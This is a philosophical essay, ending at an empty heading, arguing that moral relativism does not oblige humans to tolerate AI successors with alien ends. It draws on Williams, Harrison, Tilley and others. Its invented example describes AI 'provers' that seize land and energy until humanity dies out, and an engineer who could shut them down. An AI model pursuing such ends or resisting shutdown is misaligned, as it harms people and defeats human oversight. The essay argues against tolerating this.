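# Why moral relativism does not entail tolerance of AI successors' ends

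## What relativism claims, and what tolerating AI successors would mean

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standard of some person or group. Moral objectivism, by contrast, holds that some moral judgments are true for everyone, whatever standard they accept. Relativist ideas go back at least to the Greek sophist Protagoras. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last revised June 2026), moral philosophers generally felt no need to take a position on relativism until the twentieth century, when anthropologists began to challenge the assumption that Western values were superior to all others.

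Many people draw a practical lesson from relativism: if no moral standard holds for everyone, nobody has the right to impose theirs on anybody else. The same lesson can seem to apply to AI successors, meaning artificial agents that would take over from humanity the control of its future, whether or not humans survive. Such agents might have alien ends, that is, final goals that humans do not share and that give human life and happiness no weight. The reasoning then goes roughly as follows:

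1. Moral judgments are true only relative to some standard.
2. AI successors would have a standard of their own, different from any human one.
3. Therefore, humans have no standing to object to what the successors do, or to stop them.

Advocates of AI succession also have arguments that do not depend on relativism. The argument from relativism deserves separate treatment because it seems to assume so little. One need not believe that the successors would be wiser or happier than humans, only that morality is relative. But the first premise is about what makes moral judgments true, and it is not obvious how a conclusion about what humans may do follows from it.

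### Three theses under one name

"Relativism" can refer to three different claims. The first, descriptive relativism, is about what people in fact believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* gives a story from Herodotus as an early case of reflection on moral diversity. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks at his court what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers' bodies, as a people called the Callatiae did. They answered that nothing would persuade them. Darius then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn their fathers' bodies, as the Greeks did, and the suggestion horrified them. Descriptive relativists generalise from such cases that moral disagreements between societies run deep and matter much more than whatever the societies agree on.

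Critics reply that many apparent moral disagreements are really factual. Two societies may differ over homosexuality because one believes that God punishes it with eternal damnation, and without that belief they might agree. This is a serious reply for disagreements between humans, but it does not apply to disagreements with AI successors that have alien ends, because these successors by definition differ from humans in what they ultimately want.

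Metaethical relativism is a claim about moral truth, and it is moral relativism proper. On this view "Polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society's standard and false relative to another's, and there is no further question whether it is true, period. It is easy to confuse this with the harmless idea that circumstances matter. Someone who judges acts by their consequences may think polygamy right in a society where it does good and wrong in a society where it does harm, but that person is no relativist, since both verdicts could be true for everyone. It is also easy to confuse relativism with nihilism, the view that no moral code is true at all. A relativist in Oslo can say that slavery is unjust and mean it. She adds only that her judgment is true relative to a moral framework that most Norwegians now share and most white South Carolinians of the eighteenth century did not, and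 that nobody can prove her framework superior to theirs. (Relativists differ over whether the standard that counts is that of the person who acts or that of the person who judges, and a good deal turns on the answer.)

Descriptive relativism does not establish metaethical relativism. People have also disagreed about how human beings came to exist, but it does not follow that no single account is correct. Most relativists therefore also claim that reason cannot always settle fundamental moral disagreements.

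Normative relativism, as Wong (1998) defines it in *Moral relativism*, is a rule of conduct under which it is wrong to judge people who live by a different morality or to interfere with what they do. David Wong defends a form of metaethical relativism himself, but he keeps the two doctrines separate. The reasoning about AI successors starts from the metaethical thesis and concludes with the normative one. Bernard Williams disparaged this move as "vulgar relativism", and most philosophers regard it as a mistake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

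### What it is to tolerate something

To tolerate conduct is to have a policy of not interfering with it even though it rests on moral judgments that one rejects. A vegetarian who thinks it wrong to kill animals for food but leaves the local butcher in peace tolerates his trade. Her neighbour, who has never thought about the matter, is merely indifferent, and the butcher's customers approve of what he does. Neither the neighbour nor the customers can tolerate the butcher's trade, because they reject nothing in it.

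Tolerance is therefore compatible with strong disapproval. Ressler (2008) points out in *Relativism and Tolerance Revisited* that a person may tolerate a practice because she does not know whether it is right, but she may also know that it is wrong and tolerate it out of respect for other people's autonomy. Objectivists have defended tolerance on such grounds at least since John Locke, and they typically add that judging a society wrong in some respect does not commit anyone to interfering with it. So nobody needs to be a relativist to be tolerant. The open question is whether a relativist must be tolerant.

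### How relativism came to be linked with tolerance

The Finnish social scientist Edvard Westermarck drew an early, cautious link between relativism and tolerance in *Ethical Relativity* (1932). He thought moral theory influenced moral practice less than ethical writers supposed. But if it had any influence, he wrote in a passage Ressler quotes, people who came to see that morality has no absolute standard might become more tolerant, and also more critical in their judgments.

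There is now some evidence for this psychological prediction. The studies cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show some correlation between accepting relativism and being tolerant, and between regarding a moral issue as objective and being less tolerant of those who disagree about it, although other factors clearly matter too. People are also more likely to give objectivist answers when the parties to a moral dispute share a culture than when they come from very different ones, which may help explain why tolerance can seem the natural response when the other party is a machine. But a correlation between holding a belief and tending to behave a certain way does not establish what the belief commits people to. Westermarck did not think his theory required him to adopt anyone else's point of view. He held that his moral judgments assessed other people's conduct by his own feelings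 about right and wrong, not theirs.

Five years later the philosopher W. T. Stace agreed with Westermarck that we would be more tolerant if we believed any moral standard was as good as any other, but he used this as an argument against relativism, because we would then also tolerate widow-burning, slavery and torture. Stace (1937), in *The Concept of Morals*, concluded that a relativism on which every code is as good as every other "denies the difference between good and evil altogether". William Swabey defended Westermarck in 1942. He wrote that Westermarck meant the tolerance that would remain after people had sifted their moral judgments and kept the ones that expressed their real feelings, not an indiscriminate acceptance of abominations.

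Swabey's reply seems fair to Westermarck, but Stace's argument has a more basic problem. Stace, like Westermarck, discusses what believers in relativism are likely to do. That is not enough to refute relativism, since a doctrine may have regrettable effects on its believers and still be true. To refute it, Stace would have to show that relativism obliges its adherents to put up with widow-burning. Someone who invokes relativism on behalf of AI successors has to show a very similar obligation, though they welcome that result.

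The best-known attempt to put the link between relativism and tolerance to political use came from the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, who described relativism as being in practice "a philosophy of tolerance". In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing what became the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, he wrote a "Statement on Human Rights" in response to a UNESCO survey. He argued that standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, and that "universal" rights encoded Euro-American notions of the individual and of private property and would end up serving imperialist objectives. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), he wrote in a personal capacity, but the association's journal published the text and it later came to stand as something of an official position. Many members did not agree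 with it.

There are at least two arguments here, one political and one relativist. The political argument is that European powers had treated weaker societies so badly that it was wise to put barriers in the powers' way. An objectivist could accept all of this, and the argument is stronger if the powers had acted wrongly by a standard that applied to them too. The relativist argument ran into difficulty over Nazi Germany, as *Moral Relativism* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course at Pomona College, explains. The statement expresses the hope that "underlying cultural values" would lead the peoples of such states to put a brake on discrimination and conquest, and it evidently allows outsiders to appeal to those values. It does not suggest that Nazi standards were valid for Nazis and so beyond the reach of outsiders. But if outsiders may use their own values in deciding whether to call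 on Germans to reject Nazism, why may they not use the same values in deciding whether to do something more direct? The notes credit the anthropologist Julian Steward with a clear criticism of the statement on this point in a 1948 letter.

The association changed its position in 1999, when a majority of its members voted for a declaration that committed anthropologists to protect human rights and to protest when anyone makes human difference the basis for violence and abuse.

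### An invented example: the provers

Herskovits wanted to protect weak societies from strong ones. With AI successors, the humans being asked to tolerate them might well be the weaker party. The following hypothetical case illustrates this and is not a forecast.

Suppose engineers build a population of AI systems, the provers, whose only final end is to extend mathematical proof. The provers are not hostile to humans, but they take the land and energy their machines need, and humanity dies out because too little is left to live on. The provers give human happiness no weight, so they see no loss to weigh against the theorems.

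Relativism is a thesis about moral judgments, and a system can pursue a goal without making any, as a chess program pursues checkmate. So suppose that the provers also have a moral code, under which conduct is right when it extends proof further than any alternative would, and that they praise and blame one another by that code. "It was right to cover the wheat fields with machines" is then true relative to their code and false relative to nearly every human one.

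Not every relativist would grant the provers' code this standing. In later work, Wong accepts only moralities that satisfy constraints drawn from human nature and the circumstances of human life, and it is unclear how to apply those constraints to nonhuman beings. Philippa Foot allowed that some moral judgments are true only relative to a society's standards, but she held that others are objectively true, including the judgment that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong. To consider the first premise in its strongest form, this report assumes for the sake of argument that the provers' code counts as fully as any other.

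### Three things tolerance might ask

Someone who tells humans to tolerate the provers could be asking for any of the following:

- Humans should not condemn the provers' ends.
- Humans should not interfere with the provers once they exist.
- Humans should not prevent anyone from creating the provers.

Tolerance, as defined above, is compatible with condemnation. A human who calls the provers' ends monstrous but leaves the provers alone has tolerated them. Normative relativism in Wong's sense is stricter, since it rules out passing judgment as well as interfering. People who give up condemnation can still interfere. They dam rivers without thinking that rivers do wrong, and they could likewise defend their farmland against the provers without condemning them.

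Not interfering is tolerance in the strict sense, and humans would lose a great deal by practicing it here. A vegetarian loses nothing by leaving the butcher alone, but the provers take what humans live on, so a rule against interfering would forbid humans to defend a field or a power station. Karl Popper argued that a tolerant society that is not prepared to defend itself against the intolerant will be destroyed, and its tolerance with it. His argument does not depend on whether morality is relative, and it means that anyone who demands such tolerance on behalf of the provers must give humans a very strong reason to accept it.

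The demand not to prevent the provers' creation differs in kind from the other two. Before anyone builds the provers, nobody makes judgments by their standard, and there is no conduct of theirs to leave alone. If a society passes a law against building them, the law interferes with the engineers and investors who wanted to go ahead, but not with any existing successor. Similarly, a law that forbids the members of a religious minority to have children is certainly intolerant, but the people whose conduct it fails to tolerate are the would-be parents.

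The would-be builders may well have a complaint, perhaps because they think mathematics matters more than human survival, or perhaps only because they want to be free to pursue their research. Either way, their dispute with the rest of society is between humans who share many standards. The alien standard in the second premise belongs to neither side, so it cannot protect the builders from interference.

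## Williams on Ashanti human sacrifice and vulgar relativism

The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1972), in *Interlude*, a short chapter of his first book, criticised the inference from relativism to tolerance. His example was human sacrifice among the Ashanti, a people of what is now Ghana. He took relativism in the form that he thought most distinctive and most influential, and he reduced it to three propositions:

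1. The only coherent meaning of "right" is "right for a given society".
2. "Right for a given society" has a functionalist sense. Roughly, a practice is right for a society if it helps to keep that society going.
3. Therefore, it is wrong for people in one society to condemn the values of another society or to interfere with them.

Williams noted that vulgar relativism was popular with some liberal colonialists, notably British administrators in places like West Africa where white men held no land. He thought it was clearly inconsistent, but allowed that it may have done some good there, as other muddled doctrines have.

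A moral relativist need not accept the functionalist proposition, since a judgment can be true relative to the Ashanti moral code whether or not that code keeps Ashanti society going. The inconsistency does not depend on functionalism either, because it arises between the claim that "right" always means "right for a given society" and the ban on interfering with other societies. If the claim is true, "wrong" must likewise mean "wrong for a given society", yet the ban applies to every society, including any whose own values favour interference. Daniel Callcut, in *Wrestling with relativism*, an essay on Williams, imagines an aggressive warrior society debating whether to interfere with its neighbours. Its own values may well support doing so. Anyone who insists that the warriors would still be wrong is using "wrong" in a non-relative sense, which the claim about meaning excludes.

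### From "right for the Ashanti" to "no business to interfere"

How could anyone miss such a plain inconsistency? Williams's answer is that people slide through a series of very similar sentences:

1. Human sacrifice was right for the Ashanti.
2. Human sacrifice was right among the Ashanti.
3. Human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right.
4. We had no business to interfere with it.

In the opening sentence, "for the Ashanti" specifies what the rightness is relative to. On the functionalist reading, the sentence means only that sacrifice helped to maintain Ashanti society. "Right among the Ashanti" is ambiguous, because "among the Ashanti" could name either the society to which rightness is relative or the place where the sacrifices happened. In the next sentence, "among the Ashanti" modifies "human sacrifice", so it can only name the place, and "right" has no qualifier.

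Gilbert Harman (1978), in *What is Moral Relativism?*, compares relative moral judgments with judgments of height. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall apart from any comparison class. If a jockey is tall for a jockey, it does not follow that he is tall, or that he needs to duck in doorways.

The final step about the Ashanti is quite natural compared with the earlier ones. If the sacrifices had been right without qualification, outsiders would have needed a very good excuse for stopping them. But a relativist is never entitled to claim that they were right without qualification.

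According to Williams, the most that the theory allows a relativist to say is that it was right for *our* society not to interfere with Ashanti society, where "right for" means functionally valuable for. He objects that people meant more than this, and that the claim is very doubtful anyway. It is a factual claim about Britain, so a colonial official who made it would have to show that British society was better able to maintain itself by leaving the Ashanti alone, and the evidence might support the opposite conclusion. The claim also has nothing to do with respect for the Ashanti, since suppressing their customs would have been right for Britain by the same test if it had made Britain more stable.

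Harman (2015), who defends a form of relativism, objects in *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish edition of a 1975 paper, that most arguments against relativism define it as an inconsistent thesis. He cites Williams's chapter as an example. These critics take relativism to claim both that there are no universal moral principles and that everyone ought to follow the principles of their own group. The second claim itself looks like a universal moral principle. Harman agrees that this combination fails, but he sees no reason why a relativist could not find a better definition. He defines relativism as a thesis about logical form, according to which certain judgments of wrongness make sense only in relation to some agreement between people. In the 1978 paper, Harman doubts whether a rule that everyone should follow their own society's principles is clearly a version of relativism.

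Harman seems right about this, but it does not help anyone who wants to derive tolerance from relativism. The inconsistency charge refutes the inference from relativism to tolerance, not relativism itself, and people who say that humans have no standing to object to AI successors need that inference. A more careful definition of relativism helps them only if tolerance follows from it. Thomas Bennigson has since defended vulgar relativism itself against the charge. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams repeated his criticism without mentioning functionalism. He wrote that people who think a relativist must be equally well disposed to everyone else's ethical beliefs are confused, because they take relativism "to issue in a nonrelativistic morality of universal toleration".

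### Making tolerance relative too

A relativist can avoid the inconsistency by treating tolerance as a relative truth like any other, instead of claiming without qualification that every society ought to be tolerant. But this also removes much of the support for tolerance, as Chris Gowans argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

If relativism is correct, the sentence "People ought to be tolerant" may be true in some societies and false in others. Relativism by itself does not entail that it is true in any society, because relativism is a view about what makes moral judgments true, not about which standards people accept. The sentence is true relative to a society only if that society's standard requires tolerance, and one has to look at the standard to find out. It is presumably false relative to the standard of Callcut's warriors. If every society in history had been like theirs,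 the sentence would be false relative to all of them, and this would not count against relativism. Gowans adds that a similar point holds for relativism about justification.

A society that values tolerance may still require only limited tolerance. Many people who don't interfere with their neighbours' diet or religion would try to stop a killing. Relative to their standard, "We ought to tolerate human sacrifice" is false, even though they would agree that people ought to be tolerant.

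Gowans mentions the possibility that a relativist could treat tolerance as the one objective moral truth and all the others as relative, but he thinks defenders of this view would have to show that the exception is not ad hoc. That looks difficult, since people usually become relativists because they think that some moral disagreements have no rational solution, and societies disagree about tolerance too. Williams makes much the same point about what he calls the central confusion of relativism. If there are ultimate moral disagreements between societies, they can include disagreements about how to regard other moral outlooks, so the fact that societies disagree cannot provide a principle to govern those attitudes.

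These considerations don't help people who want to derive intolerance from relativism either. Benito Mussolini seems to have tried to do so in a 1921 passage, which the philosopher Stephen Hicks reproduces from a book by Henry Veatch. Mussolini claims that all ideologies are of equal value, and says the modern relativist concludes from this that everybody has a right to invent an ideology and impose it as energetically as he can. His premise is close to that of the colonial administrators. Although he draws the opposite conclusion, he makes the same mistake, because a right that everybody has, whatever the standard of their society, is not a relative right.

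Relativism does not entail that outsiders may stop the sacrifices, even though it denies that any moral prohibition holds for everyone. "Outsiders may stop the sacrifices" is itself a moral judgment, so relativism makes its truth depend on a standard, as it does for any other moral judgment. A relativist therefore denies that interference is forbidden, permitted or required independently of any standard. So relativism entails neither a duty nor a permission, whether to tolerate the sacrifices or to resist them.

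Relativists can therefore be intolerant without contradicting themselves. *How to be a relativist* describes an "intolerant relativist", who agrees that norms are relative but insists that people are sometimes entitled to hold others to norms that don't bind those others. The paper concedes that many of the standard arguments against relativism have force against the tolerant kind, but argues that they have none against the intolerant kind. Even if that is right, the entitlement needs a source. The paper looks for one in an account of what makes norms binding, which goes well beyond the claim that norms are relative.

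### Cortez's men and the burglar

Williams also complained that relativists seldom think about cases in which people with different standards actually meet. He wrote that "Every society has its own standards" may be a useful maxim for social study, but that it is painless when used that way. He asked what a person should do when confronted with a human sacrifice, a question few people ever face but Cortez faced in Mexico. Bernal Díaz, who went with Cortez, recorded that the Aztecs' sacrificial temples horrified the Spaniards, who had no great moral pretensions. Williams thinks it would be absurd to call their horror merely parochial or self-righteous. To him, it indicated that they saw the Aztecs as fellow human beings and not as wild animals, though their conduct did not always indicate this.

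In the later book, Williams grants that two cultures such as the Aztecs and the Spaniards will conceptualise a ritual killing differently. But he denies that the horrified outsiders have misunderstood what they saw. A ritual killing is still the deliberate killing of a captive, and that is enough for their hostility to extend to it. He adds that they need not blame anyone, which is a separate question.

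Outsiders do sometimes misunderstand. A missionary who sees the husbands in a polygamous society as seedy bigamists, for example, ought to think again. Wider experience may rightly lead people to discount some of their reactions, or to decide that a matter they had thought moral is not. But someone who insists that people must always respond to an unfamiliar practice in these ways, however inhuman it seems, has adopted a particular moral view, which Williams finds implausible. Morality can function in a society only if people strongly internalise certain reactions, and such reactions cannot simply disappear when people meet strangers.

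Another objection is that the sacrifices were none of the Spaniards' business, because they had no right to be in Mexico. Williams answers that perhaps they had none, but that this is itself a non-relative moral judgment. Even if it is correct, what follows from it needs further argument. If a burglar breaks into a house and finds its owner attempting a murder, his trespassing presumably does not oblige him to stand aside.

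The burglar example answers the objection about trespassing, but it does not show that people may enforce a standard the other party rejects. The burglar and the owner probably both accept that murder is wrong, whereas the Spaniards and the Aztecs disagreed about the killings. Williams does not defend the conquest. He grants that many people have interfered with other societies when they should not have, without understanding them, and often with more brutality than they were trying to stop. These are good reasons for restraint, and objectivists can accept them too. He claims only that a ban on all interference cannot follow from the nature of morality itself.

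### What it takes for a society to survive

The functionalist proposition has problems of its own. If a practice is right for a society because it helps the society survive, we need to know what counts as surviving. If a society is a cultural unit defined partly by its values, then it is trivially true that it survives only if it keeps them. But if a society survives as long as certain people survive and have descendants, many claims that it must preserve its culture to survive are false. Williams thought that some Welsh nationalists confused these two ideas. They spoke of the survival of the Welsh language as a condition of the survival of Welsh society, and sometimes gave the impression that forgetting Welsh would be "literally lethal".

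Real social science is possible between these extremes. A practice that looks like an oddity may be so connected to the rest of a society that discouraging it would change far more than anyone expected. People who lose their institutions may survive physically but live without roots or hope. In Williams's view, such findings would be very important in deciding what to do, but could not settle the decision by themselves.

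Williams says we need a mildly realistic picture of who is deciding what. The case may be one of conflict, as when other societies confronted Nazi Germany, or of control, as when the central government of Ghana deals with what remains of traditional Ashanti society. (Williams chose Ghana to leave out the further complications of colonialism.) Functionalist claims alone provide no answer in either case. One reason, according to course notes from Pomona College, is that the two sides in a war do not make up a single society, so no standards can have the function of maintaining one. This raises the question of whether it follows that there are no moral standards in war.

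Cases of control also make it hard to say what counts as a society. According to the notes, colonial powers typically drew the boundaries of today's postcolonial states, and those boundaries rarely matched existing cultural and political groupings. If one group thinks it is a separate society and the other thinks they both belong to a larger one, it is pointless to ask which rules keep "the society" going until they have settled what the society is. Williams later doubted that there are many self-contained cultures at all. Cultures constantly meet and exchange practices, and nothing about a practice guarantees that it belongs to a genuinely different culture and is therefore immune to outsiders' judgments.

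### The argument applied to the provers

On behalf of the provers, the invented AI systems that pursue only mathematical proof, a vulgar relativist could argue as follows:

1. "Right" means "right for a given population of agents", human or artificial.
2. A practice is right for a population if it helps to keep that population going.
3. Therefore, it is wrong for humans to condemn the provers' values or to interfere with them.

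The same slide occurs here. Covering the wheat fields with machines was right for the provers, so it was right among the provers, so what the provers did to the wheat fields was right, so humans had no business stopping them. By the third claim, "the provers" no longer names the population to which rightness is relative and only identifies who acted.

At most, this theory allows the claim that it is right for human society not to interfere with the provers. Williams thought the corresponding claim about Britain and the Ashanti very dubious. The claim about the provers is plainly false, since humanity dies out if nobody interferes. By the functionalist test, it is right for humans to resist and right for the provers to overcome the resistance, and the test doesn't settle who should give way.

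An advocate of the provers might drop functionalism and appeal directly to their moral code, by which only the extension of proof counts. Unlike functionalism, this code might require the provers to end their own society, if they could reach one more important theorem by running all their machines to destruction. Relative to the code, "Humans ought not to interfere with the provers" may well be true, because interference would slow down the proofs. But "Humans ought to hand over their farmland" may be true relative to the code for the same reason, and both sentences are false relative to nearly every human standard. A demand on humans also needs a reason to judge human conduct by the provers' code, and the claim that moral truth is relative does not by itself provide one.

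Relativism also does not supply a duty to resist the provers. A human sect could have a code that requires its members to make way for better mathematicians. Relative to that code, they ought to tolerate the provers, and a relativist outside the sect cannot say that their judgment is false absolutely. She can still oppose the sect by her own standard and vote for a law against building provers, but she cannot cite relativism itself as support.

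Williams's distinction between conflict and control also applies here. Before anyone builds the provers, the decision is a matter of control, and humans have that control. Once the provers have started on the farmland, there is a conflict. If the provers win, they will be in the position of the central government and the remaining humans in that of the Ashanti. Humans would then have good reason to want a rule against interfering with other societies. But relativism does not entail that the provers ought to follow such a rule. That claim would be true relative to their code only if following the rule happened to extend proof.

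Humans have driven many other species off the land, and perhaps they acted wrongly. It does not follow that they have no standing to object to the provers, or that they must stand by while the provers take the wheat fields, just as the burglar's break-in does not oblige him to stand by during the murder. And if the judgment that humans acted wrongly is supposed to hold for humans and provers alike, it is not a relative one.

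Finally, someone who accepts the functionalist proposition might argue that human society would survive in its successors. This makes some sense if a society survives when its values do. Proof is only one of the many things that humans value, so suppose that instead of the provers, the engineers had built machines with a wide range of human values. After the last human has died, these machines still speak Welsh, keep their promises and look after one another. This is the reverse of the Welsh nationalists' case, in which the people could live on without the language. Welsh society has survived if a society is its values, but not if it is certain people and their descendants, unless the machines count as descendants. Choosing between these definitions does not seem to settle whether humans should accept the outcome, since a woman who minds that everyone will die will not mind less because her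 society survives on one definition.

Williams thought that people have reason to pass on their values to their immediate successors, at least their children, because wanting to reproduce one's values is a mark of having them. He was more cautious about more distant generations. His advice, based on a "relativism of distance" that is quite different from the vulgar kind, was to leave them knowledge, free inquiry and the resources for an adequate life, and not to try to seal determinate values into future society. He was writing about human generations, and it is unclear whether the advice extends to machines, but someone might cite it to argue that humans should not insist on successors who share their values. This would be an odd argument to make for the provers, because their builders would leave later human generations no resources for any life at all and would seal one determinate value,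 the extension of proof, into the whole of the future.

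## Harrison's doctor and the refused blood transfusion

A child in hospital needs a blood transfusion, the parents refuse it on religious grounds, and the doctor has to decide whether to give it anyway. Geoffrey Harrison used this case in a 1976 paper that Ressler considers the clearest analysis of whether relativism requires tolerance. Williams had accused vulgar relativists of inconsistency. Harrison thought that people who derive tolerance from relativism unknowingly shift from describing moral systems to using one.

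### Who is to decide?

Suppose a colleague tells the doctor that he should first settle with the parents who gets to decide. The colleague argues that the doctor and the parents have different moral standards and that, if morality is relative, nobody can show that either standard is correct. He concludes that the doctor should leave the decision to the parents because he cannot claim that his own standard is superior.

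Harrison answers that "Who is to decide?" is part of the question "What should be done?" and does not come before it. If the doctor leaves the matter to the parents, the child goes without blood, and the doctor has decided that their wishes should prevail over his own view of what the child needs. He may have good reasons for this, such as a belief that parents have authority over their children or that people should be free to live by their faith. But these are moral reasons, and he has to judge whether they are strong enough when a child may die.

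Many doctors would respect an adult's refusal of blood for herself but override the same refusal when parents make it for a child. Relativism cannot explain the difference, because the religious belief is the same in both cases and is equally true relative to the standard of that faith. The doctors distinguish the cases because their own standard gives people more authority over their own lives than over other people's.

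The law or the hospital's rules often settle who decides, so a doctor need not form any view about transfusions, and following the rules is often sensible. But the doctor still decides to follow them, and he would have to think again if they seemed monstrous. Harrison's argument also does not show that the doctor ought to give the transfusion. Overriding the parents is a moral decision too, and a doctor who defers to them while thinking them badly mistaken is being tolerant in the ordinary sense.

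### Observers and participants

Harrison distinguishes between observers of moral systems and participants in one. A sociologist studying the hospital might find that the transfusion is right by the standard of most of the staff and wrong by the parents' standard, and she might know of no argument that would bring the two sides to agree. She can publish these findings without taking a view on what should happen to the child. But if the doctor asks her to hold the child's arm still, she has to help or refuse, and she can't decide which from her findings alone, without a moral standard of her own.

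On Harrison's account, relativism is an observer's theory, whereas only participants can be tolerant or advocate tolerance. A relativist can recommend tolerance, but he then "becomes a user of a moral system" (quoted in Ressler) and no longer speaks simply as a relativist. The same is true if he recommends intolerance.

Harrison blames the phrase "one system is as good as another" for the common belief that relativism requires tolerance. An observer who says this may mean only that the doctor's code and the parents' code are equally consistent and coherent, or that neither follows from the facts any better than the other. Nobody has a duty to tolerate a code just because it is consistent. A participant who says it might mean that the two codes are equally good morally, which does sound like a reason to leave the parents alone. But this is a strange thing for a participant to say, because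 anyone who adopts a morality has to reject whatever in its rivals is incompatible with it. A doctor who believes that he must save the child cannot also believe that letting the child die would be just as good.

### "Impose" and "no right to interfere"

Tilley (1994), in *Cultural Relativism and Tolerance*, finds a similar ambiguity in the claim that we cannot impose our morality on other cultures. People argue that relativism implies this claim, that we must therefore refrain from imposing our morality, and that to refrain is to be tolerant. John Tilley points out that "imposing our morality" on people of another culture could mean any of these:

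- saying that they are obligated to do what we are obligated to do, and being confident that this is true;
- forcing them to comply with a moral demand simply because we are subject to it;
- making them victims of our morality, that is, harming innocent people as a result of our moral views.

In the seventeenth century, the Crimean Tatars raided the Russians and Cossacks every year and sold their captives as slaves. They thought this was permissible, and some probably thought they had a duty to take part. Suppose these Tatars had been relativists. They would have accepted that "We are obligated to conduct raids" could be true while "Russians are obligated to conduct raids" was false, so they would not have imposed their morality in the sense of making doubtful claims about Russian duties. But they could have kept raiding without inconsistency. Tolerance requires people to refrain from coercion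 and harm, but relativism only gives them a reason to be careful about what they say.

Tilley also criticises the stock objection to deriving tolerance from relativism. The objection is that relativism implies an act is right if and only if it is customary in the agent's society, so intolerance is right wherever it is customary. Tilley thinks this is uncharitable, because a relativist may hold only that an act must be customary to be right, not that being customary is enough. Similarly, a bachelor must be unmarried, but not every unmarried person is a bachelor. On this view, it does not follow that customary intolerance is right.

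This correction is fair, but it does not seem to help the claim that relativism requires tolerance. Leaving the neighbours in peace is not customary among Callcut's warriors, so even on Tilley's more charitable reading it is not right for them to do so, and they can hardly have a duty to do what is not right.

Ressler reports that Michael Wreen identified an equivocation in the phrase "no one has a right to interfere" in 2001 and returned to it in a 2003 paper with Hye-Kyung Kim. A relativist can truly say that the doctor has no right to interfere that is valid by every standard. The parents may take this to mean that the doctor has a duty not to interfere. But they also have no right to be left alone that is valid by every standard.

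### Relativists who were not tolerant

Gordon Graham disputes the broader view that relativism goes with tolerance and objectivism with the suppression of error. In his chapter of Heyd's collection *Toleration* (1996), he gives Nietzsche and Mussolini as counterexamples. Nietzsche believed that objective moral truth was an illusion, but he did not conclude that all moral views deserve equal respect. On Graham's reading, he thought that without truth, only the strength of the will behind a view could make it superior to another. Nietzsche sometimes suggests that a supremely confident person could tolerate the wills of lesser beings, but Graham thinks such a person could just as consistently suppress them.

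According to Graham, Mussolini believed that war, not truth or reason, decides between cultures. Mussolini could not derive a universal right to conquest from relativism, but Graham needs only the weaker claim that someone can consistently believe that no culture's morality is truer than any other's and still want to conquer the others. This seems clearly possible. A relativist who finds another culture contemptible can admit that it is contemptible only by her own culture's standard and still act on that standard.

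Nietzsche and Mussolini may not have been relativists in the strict sense. Graham associates Nietzsche with "radical subjectivism", and Tilley, who also uses Mussolini as an example, does not claim that Mussolini held exactly the relativism under discussion. But the claim about consistency does not depend on what either man believed.

Graham also argues that tolerance fits best with objectivism. A mathematician may believe both that there is a truth to find and that the only way to find it is to let other people dispute his proofs. Mill thought something similar about morality, and wanted people to tolerate the public expression of views they believed were wrong. Graham recognises that the comparison with mathematics is contentious, since J. L. Mackie and others think that moral disagreements are quite unlike scientific ones. The comparison also supports only a limited kind of tolerance.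 The doctor may learn something by hearing the parents out, but he could still give the transfusion afterwards. Likewise, a society could let philosophers publish arguments for building the provers, in case they are right, and still forbid anyone to build one.

### Responding to equality with competition

Harrison assumes a sharp distinction between facts and values, and he acknowledged that he was being dogmatic about this. Someone who rejects the distinction might say that people who discover that moral systems are equal ought to change their attitude to them, because it would be hypocritical to keep treating their own as superior. Ressler tries to show that tolerance would not follow even if a response to relativism had to reflect the equality of moral systems, a requirement he doubts anyone could justify.

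A person who welcomes the equality of moral systems may treat them all as equally good, which Ressler thinks leads to tolerance. But a person who deplores it may conclude that her own system is as bad as the ones she despises, and end up in apathy or contempt. Or a person may regard the equality as a neutral fact, as an athlete regards a level playing field. The athlete can respect her rivals, and even be friends with them, while doing her best to beat them. Moral systems that are equal in some respect still compete for adherents and resources, so a relativist can side with her own system in that competition.

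Ressler may concede too much about the person who welcomes the equality. When two codes require incompatible things, treating them as equally good does not obviously mean tolerance. A doctor who wanted to treat his own code and the parents' code equally could toss a coin, whereas always deferring to the parents would favour theirs.

The sporting comparison also has a weakness, because athletes accept common rules and rival moralities may have none. Ressler mentions harsher forms of competition, including an attempt to destroy every rival system and its adherents. The fact that the systems are equal does not by itself rule this out. People have excellent moral reasons to reject it, but those reasons come from their own moralities.

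### Who is to decide about the provers?

Suppose an engineer in charge of the power grid could still shut down the provers before they use up the land and energy that humans need. An advocate of the provers tells her that it is not for humans to decide whose ends should prevail. If she accepts this and leaves the power on, humanity dies out, and she has decided to let the provers' ends prevail.

She might defer because she thinks that humans have treated the planet badly and should make way for somebody else, or that every intelligent being deserves to pursue its own projects. These are familiar human moral ideas, and other humans can argue with her about them. Her reason for deferring would come from a human morality, just as the doctor's reason for deferring to the parents comes from his own. If she deferred because she had come to accept the provers' code, that would be approval rather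 than tolerance.

The engineer is also deciding for other people. The doctor defers to a patient who refuses blood for herself, but most of the people who would starve have not agreed to do so for the sake of better mathematics. A morality that lets an adult refuse blood for herself may well not let an engineer give up everyone else's food.

Her adviser might insist that the provers' code is as good as any human one. It may even be better in Harrison's non-moral sense, because a code with a single principle is easier to keep consistent than the mix of loyalties, rights and sympathies that most people live by. But this would give the engineer a reason to leave the power on only if she cared more about consistency than about people.

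A rule against imposing one's morality on others does not support tolerating the provers either. The provers do not require humans to prove theorems, just as the Tatars did not require Russians to go on slave raids. But humans starve because the provers follow their own code, which makes those humans victims of the provers' morality in Tilley's sense. If the rule forbids making victims of others, the provers are already breaking it.

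Ressler's athlete can take a defeat calmly because there will be other matches, but humans who lost to the provers would not get another chance. So even if the engineer regards the two codes as equal competitors, she has, by almost any human standard, much more reason than an athlete to try to win.

### Are relativists in fact more tolerant?

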